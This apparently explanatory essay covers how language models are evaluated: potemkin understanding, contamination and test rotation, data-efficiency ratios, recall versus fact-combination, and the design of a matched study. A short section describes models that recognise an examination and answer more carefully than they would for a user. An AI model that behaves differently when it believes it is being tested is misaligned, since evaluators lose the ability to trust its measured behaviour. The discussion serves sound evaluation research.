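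Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0). A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only if she has the correct interpretation, *f*\*. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

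"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition of each concept as its keystone, the question from which understanding is inferred. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, produce new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

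| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first reported rate is double the error rate, so that a model that guesses and gets half the examples wrong scores 1.

In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. GPT-4o was inconsistent in about 32% of cases and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in about 1.5%. Inconsistency is useful evidence because the examiner can tell that the model's interpretation has changed without knowing what it is.

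*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they cannot use. It also complains that the paper it discusses has no human baseline and that doubling the rates makes them look worse. The post therefore halves all three columns, although the paper describes only the classification rates as doubled. It still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and guesses that people's error rates would be lower.

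The missing human baseline is the most serious of these problems. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Such examples are weaker evidence than measuring how often people make them. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns against this habit of assuming, without checking, that people would do well on a test. Some of the errors may also have little to do with understanding. A model processes tokens rather than sounds, so it may be poor at finding rhymes even if it understands what a rhyme is.

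The researchers also considered whether a definition is too easy to serve as a keystone. They added several correct classifications to the keystone, then tested models on ten more. Accuracy improved only modestly. If that result holds for newer models, correct answers to a few well-chosen questions don't guarantee correct answers to the rest, so an examiner should ask many varied questions and report how often the model fails. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly argues that models can explain procedures they can't reliably carry out.

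There is other evidence that models and people make different kinds of mistakes. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models stand in for human participants in standard psychological tasks, including one on probability matching. If a light is red 70% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on red every time, but many people bet on red about 70% of the time. Only 30% of the human participants chose the best strategy, while every model did. Most models also reversed the usual human pattern in a task on sunk costs. Even better-than-human answers are a problem for the analogy, because it assumes that models and people make the same kinds of mistakes.

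Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new ones, because human tests are calibrated on people. To compare two groups, a test needs measurement invariance, which roughly means that members of either group with the same ability can expect the same score. Researchers can't assume that this holds between people and language models. Writing new tests doesn't remove the difficulty, however, because "moral reasoning" and "synthesis" are words for things that people do. Freiesleben argues for starting with human theories because readers will understand such words in the human sense, whatever the examiner intends.

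### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test in two ways. It may recognise a particular question, such as a well-known moral dilemma, and repeat what people have written about it (contamination). It may also recognise that an unfamiliar question reads like an examination, and answer more carefully than it would for a user. In the second case, a probe's score would accurately measure the model's behaviour in tests but would be a poor guide to its behaviour outside them.

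Moral probes are especially likely to miss what they claim to measure, because a model may have learned which answers examiners approve of. Alexander and Kling compare this to surveys, where people may answer differently if they believe the results will affect policy. They suggest testing whether a model gives different advice when told that someone will act on it, but they do not run that test.

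An examiner could put Tom's case to a model both as a numbered examination question and as a worried message from Mara. Suppose the model advises reporting him in 95% of 200 runs of the examination version and 80% of 200 runs of the message. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 15-point gap, but the particular wording might, since Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing a situation could change a model's choice almost completely. The examiner should therefore write several versions of each kind and check whether the gap between the two kinds exceeds the spread within them. Asking the model whether it thought it was taking a test helps little, because that self-report would also need checking.

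Realistic framing can also keep a probe from measuring what it is meant to measure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) repeated classic psychology experiments with language models playing assigned characters. In one, a stranger either did or did not do the character a favour and then made a costly request. With or without the favour, models playing an agreeable character complied every time and those playing a disagreeable one almost never did. The experiment was supposed to measure reciprocity, but the character's description determined the result. An examiner who describes Mara as "a loyal sister" might similarly measure only the model's response to the word "loyal".

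The same study treats refusals as a threat to validity, because they determine which answers the examiner gets to see. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 moral questions and answers 56 of the other 70 well. It scores 80% on the questions it answered and 56% on the full set. Reporting only the 80% would be misleading if the model refused the hardest questions.

### How probes age and what renewing them costs

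A published probe can end up in training data, and Bean and colleagues point out that this is likely even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower process that can happen without any leak. When many researchers compete on the same benchmark, they keep the training methods that raise its scores, so over time the field selects methods that suit that particular benchmark.

An easy precaution is to put a canary string, a unique run of characters, in the published file so that developers can find the file and exclude it from training. This works only if developers cooperate, and it misses blog posts that discuss the questions without copying the string. Bean and colleagues also recommend keeping some items private. If a model does much better on the public items than on private ones of equal difficulty, it was probably trained on the public ones or something close to them.

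Keeping every item private gives stronger protection, but outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes, bias or poor marking criteria. Privacy is also hard to maintain. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the examiner has to send the developer the questions, and if another company's model does the marking, that company receives the marking scheme as well. Secrecy doesn't keep a test hard either, as the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

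Rotating the items limits the damage from a leak, because each set is in use for only a short time. But it requires continual writing and grading, and a new set is never exactly as hard as the old one. Suppose a model scores 60% on this year's probes and its successor scores 64% on next year's. If the older model scores only 52% on the new set, that set is 8 points harder for it, and the successor's advantage on the same questions is 12 points, not 4. The examiner can make this comparison only if the older model is still available unchanged, which is a good reason to include an open model whose parameters anyone can store.

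Writers' expectations can also affect the new questions they write. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) tested whether a model could name unfamiliar functions in computer programs, and its authors wrote those functions themselves. They acknowledge that, because they expected the model to fail, they may have unintentionally written functions that are hard to name. They recommend that someone who doesn't know the hypothesis write the functions instead. For depth probes, this means hiring writers who understand synthesis or moral philosophy but don't know which models the examiner expects to do well.

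Generating items by program is the easiest way to get fresh ones in large numbers. It works best when a program can also work out the answers, so it suits puzzles and routing questions better than dilemmas. A program could change the fees and names in the harbour charter, but the trap involving the fishing crews would stay the same until someone thought of a new one.

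## Depth probes beside the recall and math benchmarks of data-efficiency studies

New depth probes take a long time to write and a lot of work to grade. That may be manageable for an examiner with one finished model, but researchers who study data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of training text) may train dozens of models and have to test each one. They mostly rely on tests that a program can score, such as factual recall and school mathematics. A training method that reduces the amount of text a model needs to learn facts may or may not reduce the amount it needs to learn to combine them.

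### Data efficiency as a ratio

Data efficiency compares a new training method with a baseline:

data efficiency = tokens the baseline needs to reach a score / tokens the new method needs to reach it

If the baseline needs 1 billion tokens to reach a score that the new method reaches with 200 million, the new method is five times as data-efficient. This ratio depends on the baseline and the target score.

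In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model they could train on a fixed amount of text with no limit on computation. They expect this problem to become more pressing, citing estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by only 3%.

Kim and colleagues limited the training text to 200 million tokens and measured loss on web text not used in training. Their baseline repeats the training text and uses larger models until they overfit, learning quirks of that text that don't help with new text. Its best loss was 3.75. The new method adds much stronger weight decay, which discourages overfitting by keeping the parameters small. It also averages the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained models. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.17 as the models became larger and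 more numerous.

To convert this into a ratio, they trained the baseline on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve:

L(D) = A / D<sup>α</sup> + E

Here *D* is the number of tokens, *E* is the limit the loss approaches as *D* grows, and *A* and *α* describe how fast the loss falls towards that limit. On this curve, the baseline needs about 1.03 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.17, 5.17 times as many as the new method used.

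Loss falls slowly as text is added, so a modest improvement in loss can produce a large data-efficiency ratio. The fitted floors were around 1.92 and the exponents around 0.235. With those values, the new method reduces the loss above the floor by about a third, from 1.83 to 1.25, which gives a data-efficiency ratio of (1.83/1.25)<sup>1/0.235</sup>, or about 5.

The 5.17 figure is for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models, and Kim and colleagues advise treating such limits as rough estimates. The best ensemble they trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was 3.75 times as data-efficient as the baseline.

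They then tried three multiple-choice tests: PIQA, on everyday physical tasks, and SciQ and ARC Easy, on school science. The best ensemble beat the best model without the stronger weight decay by over 9% on average. The researchers settled on their methods before looking at any of these tests, so they could not have picked a method because it did well on them.

Their largest ratio comes from mathematics. They continued training the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a collection of mathematical web text. The table gives average scores on GSM8K, MATH and MathQA.

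| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.25% |
| Usual settings, 4 billion tokens | 30.59% |
| Smaller batches, 4 billion tokens | 34.48% |
| Ensemble of eight models, 4 billion tokens | 40.58% |
| Usual settings, 73 billion tokens | 39.23% |

Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold gain. (Dividing 73 by 4 gives 18.25, so the 4 billion is probably rounded.) But smaller batches alone raised the score by almost 4 points, and the model trained on all 73 billion tokens was not trained with them. A better-tuned baseline would probably need fewer tokens to match the ensemble, which would lower the ratio.

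### Recall as a function of frequency

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured recall in the strict sense. They trained eight models of 172 million to 432 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They estimated how often the text stated a fact by counting the sentences that mentioned both things the fact connects, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. They tested the models with BEAR, a set of factual questions. Each possible answer is written as a sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and the model's choice is the sentence to which it assigns the highest probability.

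The models got 26% to 33% of facts right for facts with counts below 1,024, and 79% to 89% for those with higher counts. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but not consistently on the common ones.

Christoph and colleagues describe the chance of recalling a fact that appeared *x* times as

P = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)<sup>α</sup>

where a higher *α* means that the model gains more from each appearance. Their medium-sized Llama-style model had an *α* of 0.120 and their small GPT-2-style model 0.084. For a fact that appeared 10 times, the formula gives the Llama model a 34% chance, which the GPT-2 model would reach after about 30 appearances. For one that appeared 100 times, it gives 49%, which the GPT-2 model would reach after about 730. The ratio is therefore about 3 for the rarer fact and 7 for the more common one, so even pure recall need not have a single data-efficiency ratio.

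The formula fits common facts badly, though. It predicts 62% accuracy for the Llama model on a fact that appeared 1,024 times, but the model's measured accuracy on facts at least that common was 85%. By the formula, reaching 85% would take about 3 million appearances. The overall scores imply that only about 3% of the test facts were this common, so they had little influence on the fit.

### Synthetic text that does the combining

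A model can also learn more from a small collection of text if another model first rewrites it. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their program, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, things and ideas in each document and then write about how pairs and triples of them are related. The researchers used the resulting 455 million tokens to train Llama 3 8B further.

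The model answered 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents without being able to consult them. Training on EntiGraph's text raised its accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents instead lowered it slightly to 38.2%, and training on paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph's text. The original Llama 3 scored 60.4% when it could search the documents during the test.

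Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model of learning. If the documents connect A with B in one place and B with C in another, a language model that only memorises what it reads will learn both connections but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph finds the chain from A to C and writes out that connection. For the invented couple from the two-hop experiments, it might write "Russ's wife was born in Showing". A model could then answer where Russ's spouse was born by recall alone, because EntiGraph had already done the synthesis when it wrote the training text.

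The trained model is still more useful, but its score doesn't measure how often it combined facts itself. GPT-4's knowledge is probably not the main cause of the gain. When the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the text, adding more of it raised accuracy at the same rate, though from a lower level.

One informal example comes closer to synthesis. The researchers asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to compare the journalist David Plotz's writing about American dentistry with his writing about the film *Fight Club*. The model produced a comparison, although each text generated with EntiGraph draws on only one article. The researchers did not measure how well the model answers questions like this.

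Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained models from scratch with a similar aim. Their system, SynPro, rephrases documents and converts them into other formats, such as questions with answers. It is rewarded for writing well, staying faithful to the source and concentrating on what the model has not yet learned. Yu and Xiong gave models with 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text recommended for their size under a standard formula.

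Yu and Xiong report that SynPro gives between 3.4 and 5.2 times the "effective tokens" of repeating the text. They calculate how much fresh text, used once in training, would give the same average score on nine multiple-choice tests as SynPro, do the same for repetition, and divide the first amount by the second. Kim and colleagues use a slightly different ratio. A ratio of 3.4 doesn't necessarily mean that repetition would match SynPro if it had 3.4 times as much original text.

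The average also hides large differences between tests. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model, SynPro raised the score on CommonsenseQA from 36.9% to 45.9% and on ARC-Challenge from 33.4% to 41.5%, but left PIQA unchanged at about 69%. As training went on, the share of factual material in SynPro's reformatted text rose from 45.3% to 54.1%, while the share of analytical and comparative material fell. A system that fills a model's factual gaps may well improve recall more than synthesis, but the nine tests can't show whether it does.

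### What the measures have in common

Only some of these measures test recall in the strict sense:

| Measure | What a good score mainly requires |
|---|---|
| BEAR | Recalling stated facts |
| SciQ and ARC Easy | Recalling school science, with some inference |
| PIQA | Judging which everyday action would work |
| Questions on EntiGraph's documents | Recalling and understanding texts that are no longer in view |
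| GSM8K, MATH and MathQA | Choosing and carrying out a method, often a familiar one |
| Loss on unseen web text | Predicting grammar, style, facts and everything else in the text |

Loss is the hardest measure to interpret because a lower loss does not show which abilities improved. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to judge a form of masking meant to reduce memorisation. In the paper's simplified theory, each text has a part that helps with other texts and a part that a model can memorise but that doesn't help with them, and masking makes the model rely more on the useful part. If the theory holds for real text, the gain should extend beyond recall.

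These measures are useful because a program can score them in minutes and they contain enough material to reveal small differences. Kim and colleagues calculated loss on 4 million tokens, and their standard error on ARC Easy was about 1 percentage point. Many of the tests also work on models too small to do much else.

Some measures also change smoothly as models grow. The probability of the right answer can rise gradually before it overtakes that of the most likely wrong answer, but accuracy changes only when it does. Suppose a small model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 4%, while its most likely wrong answer stays at 10%. The probability has quadrupled, but the model still gets the question wrong. If a larger model's probability rises from 20% to 26%, passing a wrong answer at 22%, that model now gets the question right after a much smaller relative change.

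Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same models. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on one corpus and let them look up passages during the test. The lookup helped smaller models more when measured by the probability of the right answer, but helped larger models more when measured by multiple-choice accuracy.

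Depth probes lack most of these conveniences:

| | Recall and math benchmarks | Depth probes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Recall tests ask for them, and math tests often reuse known methods | A stored answer disqualifies the question |
| Grading | A program uses an answer key | A program can grade two-hop questions, but open answers need experts or a model judge |
| Noise | Small, because there are thousands of questions | Larger, because there are fewer questions and judges make mistakes |
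| Floor effects | Small models beat chance on many tests | Small models often score at or near chance |
| Instruction training | Unnecessary when the examiner compares probabilities | Necessary for most moral arguments and self-reports |

### Floor effects

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that weak models of differing ability get about the same score. WinoGrande, where a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence and guessing scores 50%, has this problem. The eight models that Christoph and colleagues trained scored between 50.2% and 51.9%, with a standard error of 1.4 points, although their recall differed clearly. SynPro's 400-million-parameter model scored 52.0% on WinoGrande, compared with 53.0% for repetition, but gained 6 points on SciQ.

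If the new method and the baseline both score at chance, the data-efficiency ratio between them is meaningless, because a baseline trained on almost any amount of text will match the new method. This may be why Kim and colleagues ran their mathematics tests on an existing 3-billion-parameter model. A model trained on only 200 million tokens of web text would probably have solved almost none of the problems.

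BabyLM, an annual competition in training models on little text, has the same difficulty. In its smallest track, organisers limit models to 10 million words and score them on nine measures. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compare ten entries, including two of their own. On GlobalPIQA, a test of everyday physical judgement, the entries scored between 36.1 and 40.7. Half the score comes from 103 four-choice questions and half from 100 two-choice questions, so guessing would score 37.5 on average, with a standard error of about 3.3. All ten scores are within one standard error of that average.

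BabyLM also includes two measures that require more than recall. An Entity Tracking item might describe a key being moved from a drawer to a box, then test whether the model can identify the key's current location. COMPS tests whether a model attributes to a newly named animal the properties of the category it belongs to. These are very shallow depth probes, but a small base model can attempt them. The entries' scores on Entity Tracking ranged from 17 to 29.

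*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* also reports that, in controlled tasks, a model could regain its performance on familiar items without being able to apply the same computation to unseen ones. An AI system, Qiushi Engine, carried out this research autonomously, so independent researchers should replicate it before anyone relies on it.

### Moral questions and self-reports for small base models

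A base model given the case of Tom's glasses might continue the story or add a second dilemma instead of answering. The examiner can avoid this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Mara should tell his employer" and "Mara should keep his secret". The same comparison works for the version with the wedding ring, so the examiner can run a minimal-pair test even on a small base model.

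But this tests only verdicts, since the model gives no reasons for the examiner to mark. To get an argument, the examiner would have to fine-tune the model on conversations, which adds text that the data-efficiency ratio doesn't count. If a model has read 200 million tokens and then trains on thousands of moral discussions written by a much larger model, its arguments may come mainly from those discussions. The talkie team faced a similar problem when it used Claude to help train its vintage model to converse.

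Giving every model the same fine-tuning makes the comparison fairer. Yu and Xiong fine-tuned their 1.1-billion-parameter models on FLAN, a public collection of tasks with instructions. SynPro led repetition on multiple-choice tests by 4.1 points before fine-tuning and by 3.7 points after it, so differences from pretraining can survive. On moral questions, though, two fine-tuned models could give the same stock arguments even if they had learned different things in pretraining.

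Self-reports are even harder for a base model. In ordinary text, "I" refers to the person who wrote it, so a base model that continues "I chose this answer because" is predicting what a person would write. Base models also failed Lindsey's concept-injection tests. Training can teach a model to report on itself, but Binder and colleagues used about 30,000 questions to do so. A low score after such training could mean the model has little self-knowledge or it learned the reporting task badly.

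### An invented case

Synthesis is easier to test in small models. Suppose researchers use invented facts and two-hop questions to compare a new training method with a baseline. They measure how often a model recalls single facts and, separately, how often it combines two facts that it knows.

| Training | Recall | Combining two known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 200 million tokens | 40% | 20% |
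| Baseline, 300 million tokens | 45% | 25% |
| Baseline, 400 million tokens | 48% | 28% |
| Baseline, 800 million tokens | 56% | 36% |
| New method, 200 million tokens | 56% | 25% |

The baseline needs 800 million tokens to match the new method's recall and 300 million to match its ability to combine facts. The new method is therefore 4 times as efficient for recall and 1.5 times as efficient for combining facts. A paper that tested only recall could correctly report a fourfold gain, but readers would be wrong to assume that the gain applied to synthesis.

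The raw score on two-hop questions would also be misleading, because most of the apparent gain in synthesis comes from better recall. If recall of the two facts is independent, a model trained with the new method recalls both for 0.56<sup>2</sup>, or 31%, of the questions. It combines them correctly in a quarter of those cases, so it gets about 7.8% of all the questions right. The baseline would reach that score at about 500 million tokens, so the ratio would appear to be 2.5.

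The new method also combines facts less well than the baseline trained on 800 million tokens, even though both recall 56% of the facts. The baseline combines 36% of the pairs it knows, and the new method only 25%. In this example, the baseline learned something about combining facts from the extra text that the new method did not learn from less text.

### How many questions a comparison needs

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 200 questions and a score near 50%, this is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction, so a test of this size can't reliably distinguish 50% from 55%.

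To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an examiner needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 1,560

questions per model, if each model answers its own independent set. This is more than the 1,000 dilemmas in MoReBench.

Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number of questions needed. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which model is better, and similar models tend to agree. If the two models differ on 20% of the questions, about 625 shared questions are enough. If their results were unrelated, they would differ on half the questions, and the examiner would again need nearly 1,600.

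The uncertainty grows when the examiner turns a score into a ratio. Suppose the new method's 25% for combining facts comes from 200 questions. The 95% interval is roughly 19% to 31%, and the baseline reaches those scores at about 180 million and 520 million tokens. The interval for the ratio of 1.5 is therefore about 0.9 to 2.6, even if the baseline's curve is exact. The examiner would also have to write about 640 questions to find 200 for which the model knew both facts.

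More questions do not remove the variation between training runs. When Kim and colleagues repeated a run with a different random start and order of the text, the loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.008. Composition may vary much more, so researchers should train several models with each method before attributing a difference to the method.

### A matched study

Researchers could test directly whether gains in recall carry over to synthesis:

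1. **Build one corpus.** Mix invented facts into ordinary text, with each fact in its own documents and in several wordings. Some facts should be common and others rare. Each smaller training set should be part of the next larger one, so that a fact appears about four times as often in 800 million tokens as in 200 million.
2. **Train matched models.** Use the same architecture and tokeniser throughout. Train the baseline on several amounts of text and the new method on the smallest, with repeated runs of each.
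3. **Hold out combinations.** Let the text combine some pairs of facts, because models seem to need this practice, but keep other pairs apart. If the new method generates text, search that text for the held-out combinations too. Otherwise a program like EntiGraph could write the answers into the training data.
4. **Check the single facts.** Ask about each fact in new wording, and count a two-hop question only if the models under comparison know both facts.
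5. **Test the combinations.** Ask once with written steps and once without, and repeat each question with a step missing to detect shortcuts. Comparing the probabilities of possible answers makes the test usable on base models.
6. **Compare the results in two ways.** Calculate separate ratios for recall and composition, with confidence intervals. Then compare the new method with a baseline that has the same recall.

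If the two ratios are about equal, and models with the same recall combine facts equally well, the gain in recall has carried over. In the invented case, it clearly would not have. To detect the difference between 25% and 36% in that case, each model needs about 270 questions for which it knows both facts. At 56% recall, that means about 860 two-hop questions, which a program can easily write and mark.

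The study would test only the simplest kind of synthesis. Researchers could then fine-tune the larger models identically and try questions like the ones about the harbour charter or Tom's glasses, though these would need many more hours of expert work.

Several published studies contain parts of this design. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested combinations of invented facts that their model had not been trained on, but did not compare how much text two methods needed. Singh, Yu and colleagues matched their models and used one corpus, but they studied passage retrieval and used standard benchmarks. talkie and its modern twin have the same architecture and computing budget but were trained on different text.

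*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tracks three abilities separately while fine-tuning base models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Training covers reasoning from stored knowledge and reasoning from the prompt, and the tests also include questions that require both. The combined ability appeared to some extent as the other two improved, more so in the larger model. This suggests some carry-over from the separate skills to the combined one, but the study measured this only in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

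*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) is probably the closest in aim to the study proposed here. It examines how to divide a fixed training budget between reasoning data and "atomic" data, and how the best division depends on the length of the reasoning chains and how much of the subject they cover. It varies the content of the training text, whereas the proposed study would vary how the model learns from it.

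Some evidence from outside language suggests that recall and generalisation can develop at very different speeds. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained models on small artificial worlds in which each action moves the world from one state to another. In one world, some actions undo others, so a model can work out moves it has never seen. When the training sequences showed the actions but hid the intermediate states, models learned every move in their training data within 1,200 steps, but needed about 16,000 steps, 13 times as many, to get half of the unseen moves right.
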